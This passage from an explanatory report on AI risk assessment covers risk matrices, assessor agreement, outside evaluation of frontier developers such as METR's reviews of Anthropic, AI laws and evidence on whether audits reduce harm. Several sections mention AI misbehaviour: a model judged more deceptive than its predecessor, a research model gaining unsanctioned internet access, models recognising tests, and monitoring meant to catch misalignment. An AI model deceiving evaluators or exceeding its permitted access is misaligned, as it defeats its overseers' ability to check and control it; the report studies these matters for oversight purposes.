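Ratings have a different problem, which is that organisations rely heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact, as Murphy and Matthews (2026) observe in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*. Many organisations combine the two scores in a risk matrix. The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns, and might split probability at 0.5 and loss at $50,000. A risk would then be low if it is below both thresholds, medium if it is above only one, and high if it is above both.

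| Risk | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | $49,000 | Low | $24,010 |
| B | 0.51 | $1,000 | Medium | $510 |

Risk A's expected loss is about 47 times as large as B's, but a manager who dealt with medium risks first would spend the money on B. This happens because A falls just below both of the matrix's dividing lines and B falls just above one, and the matrix records only which side of each line a risk is on.

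Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such errors also occur in realistic cases. They are worst when common harms are small and rare harms are large, as is often true. For example, three risks with probabilities of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.15 and losses of $10,000, $40,000 and $60,000 have expected losses of $6,500, $14,000 and $9,000. The matrix rates the second risk, which has the largest expected loss, as low and the other two as medium. A manager who picked one at random to address would do better on average than one who followed the ratings, which is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

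*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects further examples, including one from Cox about fuel leaks. The paper comes from the developers of a rival numerical tool, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

One reasonable reply to Cox is that a matrix can still separate the extremes. In the grid above, every high risk has an expected loss of more than $25,000 and every low risk has less, so the errors all involve the medium ratings. That may be enough for an organisation that only wants to identify its worst risks. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions under which the ratings in a matrix agree with the underlying numbers.

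Better bands also limit the size of these errors. Suppose each band covers values ten times as large as the band below, on both scales, and the rating rises by one level for each band. A lower-rated risk can then have a larger expected loss than a higher-rated one, but never more than ten times larger. The first grid has no such limit, because B's loss could have been one dollar. Wisakanto and colleagues' method for AI, which ends in a risk matrix, can use bands of this width. When several scenarios concern the same feature of a system, they keep the highest rating instead of an average, so that mild scenarios don't hide a severe one.

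Risk consultants who defend the matrix add that it gets people in a workshop talking, and that critics judge it without considering the information people bring to it. This is fair, but it is a better reason to hold the discussion than to use the rating. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes professional software and information, suggests spending the time on accident scenarios and the reliability of the main safeguards instead of on whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. The agency could have the same discussion using a bow tie diagram, without rating the risk on a matrix.

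A risk matrix may be the only tool available when nobody knows the probability and the loss, but then nobody can tell which of its ratings are in the wrong order. Someone who knows both numbers can multiply them instead of using a matrix.

### Whether assessors agree

No published study appears to compare several teams' full risk assessments of the same AI system. The closest are a few studies in which more than one person, or one tool run more than once, rated part of a system or a single use of it.

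The closest match is *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), in which two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3, based on two fixed snapshots of software. In *AgentStripes* (2026), panels of judges rated 22 AI agent projects on a maturity scale, using different files of evidence about the same projects. For *Farsight* (2024), a tool that prompts developers to think about harms, seven raters judged how likely and severe 895 possible harms were, with three raters for each harm. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) had an automated judge score the same 57 clinical interactions twice.

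Simple agreement can mislead because assessors sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two assessors each rate 90 of 100 systems low risk and 10 high risk. If they assigned those ratings at random, they would still agree on about 82 systems. If they actually agree on 88, that is 6 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 18. Researchers call this ratio, 0.33, kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

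| Study | What the raters rated | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | Strength of security controls | 60% | 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the weighting |
| *AgentStripes* | Overall level, from different evidence | 50% | 0.09 |
| *Farsight* | Likelihood of harms | Not given | 0.14 |
| *Farsight* | Severity of harms | Not given | 0.09 |
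| *Toward AI epidemiology* | Risk level, same judge twice | 88% | 0.16 |

Assessors agreed best on security controls, where they could inspect the software. In 29 of 30 pairs, their scores were within one level of each other. They tended to disagree when documents described a safeguard but the software showed no sign of it, presumably because one assessor gave credit for the description. Raters agreed little more than chance would produce on the likelihood and severity of harm, which together make up risk.

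The *AgentStripes* result is a reason to worry about relying on an overall rating. When the evidence changed, the panels still largely agreed on the individual capabilities, but they put only 11 of the 22 projects at the same overall level. Small differences in capability ratings can change an overall level that depends on cutoffs.

More training might not lead assessors to agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of a mental health AI's answers. They agreed poorly on every factor, and least on whether the AI kept to proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers. When one expert gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones, because they held different views of what an AI should do for someone in distress. An average of their scores would not reflect any of their views.

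Legal categories may be easier to agree on. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two researchers and an AI model sorted 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices into risk classes from the EU's AI Act, and the model matched the researchers on 85%. The largest study of people applying those classes doesn't show how far they agree. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner watched 11 employees of a large company classify AI systems with an online tool, then had 67 others use it on their own. Participants struggled with the legal definitions, and clear explanations and examples helped. But each of the first 11 classified a system of their own, so there was no second classification to compare.

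### What would settle the dispute

The dispute over capability tests is about whether scores predict what people can do, which researchers could find out for some dangers. The METR post proposes running large randomised trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. If models with higher scores also gave people more help in the trials, developers could rely on the benchmarks until the next trial. If not, a benchmark result wouldn't be enough to justify a release. Researchers should publish their predictions before each trial so that nobody can explain the result away afterwards.

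Time and a shortage of capable teams are bigger obstacles to laboratory trials than money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that the post gives for one leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year, and few teams can run one. Trials with expert participants will be harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success is difficult to define for a task nobody has done before.

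Testing whether ratings measure risk would take a different, cheaper study. Ten teams could assess the same five systems, with half of the teams working from identical evidence and half collecting their own. The level of agreement within each group would show how much a rating depends on the assessor and how much on the evidence. If the systems caused harms that an organisation can count, such as wrongful refusals of benefits, researchers could check a year later whether the systems with the worst ratings had done the most harm, though this check wouldn't be possible for catastrophes.

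The proposal for regular trials also assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds more danger than the benchmarks suggested. A developer can't do that after publishing its model's weights, so it would have to run the trial before the release.

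## Who should assess, and who sets the acceptable level?

A trial before release needs the developer's cooperation, because nobody else has the model yet. Developers also hold most of the evidence from other sources, such as training records, test results and logs of how people used earlier models. But they have a product to sell, so people disagree about whether developers should assess their own models and about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. These are separate questions, because an outside reviewer can confirm that a risk is low without having any say in how low it has to be.

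### The case for developers

The people who trained a model know which test questions it may have seen before, which results look wrong and what it might do with better tools. Few outsiders know these things, and a company can't simply publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

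Rules written early could also lock in the wrong method. If a legislature had decided in 2023 that developers could release only models that scored below virologists on a set of biology questions, the rule would have barred the leading models by 2025, although that year's laboratory trial did not show that they helped novices finish the laboratory work. A company can correct such a mistake in its own policy within weeks, though several have used the same freedom to weaken their promises.

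Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned to pass it in training. Companies also don't make standard, structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra still wants companies to show their evidence rather than leave the public to trust their judgement, because researchers can't develop safety standards from judgements whose basis they can't see.

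### The case for outsiders

An outside assessor, unlike the developer, doesn't lose sales if a release is delayed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that independent parties check company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains more rigorously than anyone checks AI, and that other industries have had mixed results from letting companies assess themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, adds in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outsiders bring different expertise as well as fewer conflicts of interest. It also warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure, and outsiders have that problem too.

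A review that METR (2026) published in May shows that a second reader can find weaknesses in a developer's evidence. In February, Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had framed the questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

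METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the risk if it had relied only on the company's report. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields.

### How far inside an outsider can get

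Someone checking the benefits agency could submit test claims, as any member of the public can, and see which ones it refused. With access to the files, they could count how many refusals caseworkers had overturned. If they worked in the office, they might also hear that caseworkers approve refusals without reading them when the queue is long, which they would not find in the files.

The same differences matter for a frontier model. With an ordinary customer account, a tester can see whether the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but usually not what it could do without its safeguards. With access to the company's internal systems, the tester can try a version that doesn't refuse and can read the training records. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), can watch a model develop during training,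 follow the decisions about it and talk to staff.

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still use only public information and public products, so outsiders can't tell exactly how a company ran its tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Developers usually grant deeper access through private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

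They propose audits of the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models its staff use internally, because a model can do harm before customers have access to it. They also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Matches the best current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides about a particular system | Starting point for all frontier developers |
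| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions on trust across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible, so begin with pilots |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible, so begin with research |

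The last row implies that no auditor today could be sure of catching a company determined to deceive them. An honest audit can also become misleading within days or weeks as the model changes, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and expire when any of them no longer holds. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and that a government-approved body inspect the auditors, as one does for US accounting firms.

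Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if companies followed this advice. By November 2026 all three had agreements to assess OpenAI. Having prospective auditors among its authors doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it does give them an interest in the recommendation.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with eight claims, which give roughly three reasons: the models probably can't do serious harm without anyone noticing, they probably don't have dangerous aims, and if they do, monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe.

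Anthropic was more confident about some of these than others. It thought it "very unlikely" that a model had severe, undiscovered misalignment that showed up everywhere. It based this on four arguments, which drew on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it had trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Two of the four support only "somewhat unlikely" by themselves. If the misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its controls would prevent a catastrophe.

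Like the agency's barriers, these arguments offer less protection if they share a weakness. In a made-up example, the odds of misalignment start out even, and each argument multiplies the odds against it by four. Four independent arguments bring the odds to 256 to 1 against, but if the same flaw undermines two of them, the odds are only 16 to 1 against. Anthropic lists one possible flaw of this kind among its limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

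Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more access a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic also shared a draft internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. Anthropic could have vetoed the 2026 review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say that Anthropic's comments led to small changes but did not change their conclusions.

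Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Their main reason will weaken as the models improve.

They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This may be the most serious criticism, because if Anthropic would have written much the same report about a dangerous model, the report is weak evidence that these models were safe.

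Mowshowitz covered the outside review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A company has an obvious reason to quote only the second half, but a review like this is useful to the public only if people hear both.

### The new terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, reported that on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication. They feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company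 from working at another at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions.

Anthropic announced its new terms a week later. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, with METR at the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, at the lowest. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

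| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's two lower levels | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow investigations at the first level, more information at the second | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Company approval to publish | Not required | Required at the first level only | Not required |
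| What the company can withhold | Narrowly defined redactions | Narrowly defined redactions at the second level | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay |
| What assessors can say about redactions | They can publicly question them without revealing the content | The same, at the second level | In October, OpenAI said they could disclose major ones |

OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could matter as much as a redaction, because a finding published after a model's release can't influence that release. METR's terms at Anthropic look stronger as written, since METR can dispute a redaction as well as mention it.

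The first results under closer access came three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

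METR had much more information than Jurkovic and colleagues did in October, but readers could check less of its reasoning. They have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledges could plausibly be read in several ways. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. The public would still have to trust somebody, but the company wouldn't have chosen the regulator.

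Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and it has close ties to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to hand the audit to somebody else. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

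Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR was also willing to call the August report far from adequate at a time when Anthropic could have blocked the review. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release.

Money raises a similar problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so finding that the leading models are unsafe could hurt that business.

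Evaluators that work with several developers depend less on any one of them and can ask them all the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents the results of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside the companies would operate outside human control. A strict ban on working at two companies at once would make such comparisons difficult. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

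### Who decides how much is too much

METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was "low", but neither Anthropic's policy nor any law defines "low" as a number. If it meant a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, the risk would be 1,000 times the limit that US regulators set for the chance of a large release of radiation from a single reactor.

In other hazardous industries, the government usually defines the acceptable level of risk, and companies must prove they meet it. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) found this pattern in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In aviation, the regulator, not the aircraft maker or the airline, sets the tolerable rate of catastrophic failures. The US nuclear regulator requires operators to show that the annual chance of serious damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000, and that the annual chance of a large release of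 radiation is below 1 in a million. A country with 100 reactors at those limits could expect one damaged core a century and one large release every 10,000 years. The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter.

In industries such as nuclear power, a regulator sets the acceptable level of risk because the operator earns money from the plant while its neighbours live with the danger. A common limit also addresses Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because every nuclear operator in a country has to follow the same rules. Only governments could make Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations binding, though a national rule wouldn't bind developers abroad unless they wanted to sell in that country.

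A reasonable objection is that regulators can't enforce a limit on something nobody can measure. Engineers can count pump failures, but METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment. British nuclear regulation offers a partial answer, because it relies less on fixed numbers. The operator submits a safety case showing that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth. The regulator then judges each plant individually, so the government keeps the final decision without having to put a figure on every risk.

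Government oversight requires officials who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and speed needed for frontier AI, so they favour private auditors under public supervision. Waiting until the methods are mature is also risky. Behrens and Özcan note that industries often got their risk limits only after an accident. The United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

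### What the law requires

American states have so far required developers of frontier models to publish their plans and report what goes wrong. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the duties in California and New York. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The EU has gone further by giving officials the power to inspect models, block them from the market and fine providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

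| Law | Main requirements or powers | Outside check | Who sets acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | No required annual audit | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | No required annual audit | The developer |
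| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to California's and New York's | Annual independent audits from 2028 | The developer |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market | The Commission can evaluate models itself | The developer at first, but the Commission can intervene |

None of the duties listed for the three states sets a maximum level of risk. Developers write the frameworks themselves, so a state may be able to punish a company for breaking its promises but not for promising too little. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to be covered by the law.

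The Illinois audits will make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. But if auditors only compare the company's conduct with that framework, a lenient one will be easy to satisfy. This is a practical worry because Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, says the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding about the company's internal use of its models.

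The EU comes closest to taking the decision about acceptable risk away from developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it has published no figure for acceptable risk. Under the Code of Practice, developers choose their own criteria, and they may not learn that the Commission disagrees until it investigates.

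EU lawmakers have set the acceptable level of risk for the uses they ban, but for systems like the benefits agency's, the provider first decides what is acceptable. An agency that tolerated 1,000 wrongful refusals a year could claim to meet the same standard as one that tolerated 100, until a regulator or court disagreed.

The US Congress could replace the state laws. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. Calvin says it would override significant parts of those laws and make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model, but that it also contains good provisions. Mowshowitz doubts that the bill would be clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

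## Is there evidence that assessment reduces harm?

Researchers know very little about whether assessments reduce harm, although lawmakers who argue over which ones to require usually assume they do. An assessment reduces harm only if an organisation carries it out and covers what matters, somebody changes a decision because of the findings, and the change leaves people better off. Researchers know a fair amount about whether organisations do assessments and how complete they are, but less about whether the findings change decisions.

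### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 has long been a warning sign in US discrimination cases, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

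Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for these audits in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for jobs. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and the researchers then verified the results. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to applicants that the law also requires. Fourteen of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York had posted an audit.

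The study can't show that 95% of those employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether that is the case, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no audit online might also not use such a tool, or might have put the report where the students couldn't find it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

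The published audits may also be more favorable than the unpublished ones. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios are below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a financial reason not to publish poor results, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help somebody bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

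A year later the total was still small. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits.

New York City's own figures looked much better. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of the department that enforces the city's AI hiring law, told councillors that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga's *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). An audit by the New York State Comptroller that December suggested one reason, which was that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in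 the same audits.

A law can therefore produce few complaints and almost no recorded violations because nobody is checking properly. Mayuga explained to councillors that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The city's knowledge of its own AI is no more reliable, because it depends on agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

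### Federal assessments without likelihoods

In October 2023 President Biden gave the US agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and banking, 90 days to assess the risks that AI posed to it. All nine agencies complied, submitting 17 assessments in total, whereas New York had struggled with compliance.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then read all 17. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares them with six activities drawn from federal guidance.

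| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 in part |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 | None |
| Identify the potential risks, including their likelihood | 0 | 16 in part, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 in part or not at all |
| Identify mitigations | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Link each mitigation to a risk | 0 | 7 in part, 10 not at all |

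Only one of the 17 assessments gave any likelihoods, and none combined likelihood with severity. Sixteen still listed mitigations, although the agencies had not worked out how serious the risks were, and more than half of the agencies had not said which mitigation was for which risk. An official with money for only some of the mitigations could not have used these assessments to choose among them.

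The agencies blamed the deadline, the speed at which AI was changing and a lack of past data. Most of them had also followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security that didn't call for likelihoods, risk levels or links between risks and mitigations, so their assessments had the same gaps. Canada's questionnaire similarly leaves out the rate of wrongful refusals. GAO's six activities test only whether a document contains certain things, so an assessment could have passed all six with badly mistaken estimates.

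The follow-up has been slow. The department agreed with GAO, improved its template in August 2024 and planned to finish the remaining guidance by 31 March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, just before the second annual round of assessments was due, and the government later paused related infrastructure policy for a review. GAO still lists its recommendation as open. As of February 2026, the department expected to finish by 31 March 2027, two years later than planned and more than three years after the agencies submitted their assessments.

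### What made organisations change course

Even a complete assessment reduces harm only if the organisation changes what it does. AI companies have changed course in a few public cases, but tests prompted only some of those changes.

| Decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models | Tests that could no longer clearly rule out help with chemical or biological weapons |
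| In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests that found the model more deceptive than its predecessor |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 | An incident in which a research model gained limited internet access |
| An employer in the New York study stopped short of using its automated hiring tools for jobs in the city | The legal duty to commission an audit |

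The cancelled launch is the best evidence that an assessment can matter. The tests came before the decision, the results favoured holding the model back, and OpenAI gave up a product by doing so. Anthropic gave up less, since it still sold Claude Opus 4, but it added the safeguards without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the company's threshold.

OpenAI's pause shows that it responded responsibly to an accident, not that assessment reduces harm. The pause may have prevented a worse accident, but OpenAI's earlier assessments evidently hadn't prevented this one. A developer that learned nothing from its tests but reacted well to every incident would have the same record of pauses.

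The New York employer avoided the need for an audit instead of acting on the findings of one. This may or may not have helped applicants. If the tool was biased, they avoided that bias, but people presumably screened them instead, and no law requires an employer to measure and publish the bias of its recruiters.

These cases can't show how often assessments change decisions, because companies choose which decisions to announce. No developer publishes a list of the tests that worried its staff but didn't change its decisions. Anyone calculating a rate would have the same problem as the New York researchers, who could count the audits but not the employers that should have had one.

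### A long list of remedies

No published study appears to have compared organisations that assess their AI risks with similar organisations that don't, and measured which did more harm. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether New York's law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) listed 831 recommended mitigations from 13 documents. The 2026 version, *AI Risk Mitigations*, lists 2,206 from 47 documents and classifies each by who should carry it out, when, and against which risk. For this version, the researchers screened more than 12,000 records and consulted 104 experts. The database records only what people have proposed, and the researchers say it doesn't show which mitigations organisations use or how well they work.

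So a company can find hundreds of entries on testing and auditing but none on how much harm an audit prevents. The 2025 version also warns that organisations could do almost anything related to AI risk and believe, or claim, that they are practising risk management.

Counting rules has the same weakness. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 684 federal documents, some of them only proposals, covered different sectors. Finance and healthcare got less coverage than experts' ratings of their vulnerability would suggest. This gap may be worth looking into, but the researchers caution that general laws may protect a sector well even if it has little AI-specific coverage, and that heavy coverage doesn't guarantee good protection.

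In passages quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds a lack of evidence on how well mitigations for general-purpose AI work in practice. It adds that policymakers have little access to what developers know about this.

### Why incident counts don't fill the gap

The best-known databases of harm from AI are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both collect news reports, and together they list thousands of incidents. If assessments reduced harm, one might expect the number of new incidents to fall.

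Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why the numbers can't be read that way. A count of incidents mixes together how much people use AI, how often it harms them when they do, and how likely anyone is to report it. With invented figures for benefits agencies:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies using AI | 10 | 40 |
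| Wrongful refusals at each | 100 | 50 |
| Total wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that reach the news | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 40 |

Suppose a database shows a fourfold increase in recorded harm, while true harm has doubled and each agency has become twice as safe. Finding out whether assessments were working would require the true figures, which the database doesn't contain.

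Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each describing one death, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all of which must come from three entries about large groups of users, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI. A single company's disclosure can therefore account for more cases than the rest of the database combined.

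News reports also favour sudden, dramatic events described in English, so a claimant who loses two weeks' rent money seldom makes the news. Compulsory reporting could help, but Mengesha and colleagues find the existing requirements limited. Under the EU's AI Act, reports go to different authorities that have no duty to combine or share them. California's and New York's laws cover only extreme events and a few developers, and don't require public disclosure.

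Their own proposal borrows from epidemiology. The analyst defines a precise question, such as how many valid claims AI systems refuse per year among people who apply for benefits, and estimates the harm and the number of people exposed separately. The problem is "mitigating" if exposure is growing faster than harm, and "escalating" if harm is growing faster than exposure. If the plausible estimates range over more than a factor of 100, the analyst should not classify the problem.

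This is a clear improvement on counting headlines, but in the invented example it could show only that agencies had become safer, not why. They might have assessed their systems better, or the developer might have released a better model.

### What other industries have found

Researchers elsewhere have measured whether checks of this kind change outcomes, and the results are mixed.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some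 of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution by a modest amount, about 0.2 standard deviations.

The experiment was about compliance with a pollution limit, not an open-ended search for risks. It changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Still, it tracked the effects of auditing all the way to cleaner air, and the audits did little until the factories stopped paying for them directly. This is a reason to worry when AI developers choose and pay their evaluators.

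The history of the surgical safety checklist is less encouraging. Staff use it before an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the incision. In 2009 a team led by Alex Haynes reported that after eight hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. The Canadian province of Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to use it. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues reported results from 101 of them. Deaths went from 0.71% before adoption to 0.65% after, a difference that chance could explain, and complications hardly changed, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

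The two studies' results may differ because the first group of hospitals had volunteered and got training, whereas Ontario's had to report that they were using the checklist. If so, the good experience of the 15 Dutch organisations that tried out an AI impact assessment is weak evidence of what will happen when the EU requires thousands of organisations to do one, because those 15 were also volunteers and had expert guidance.

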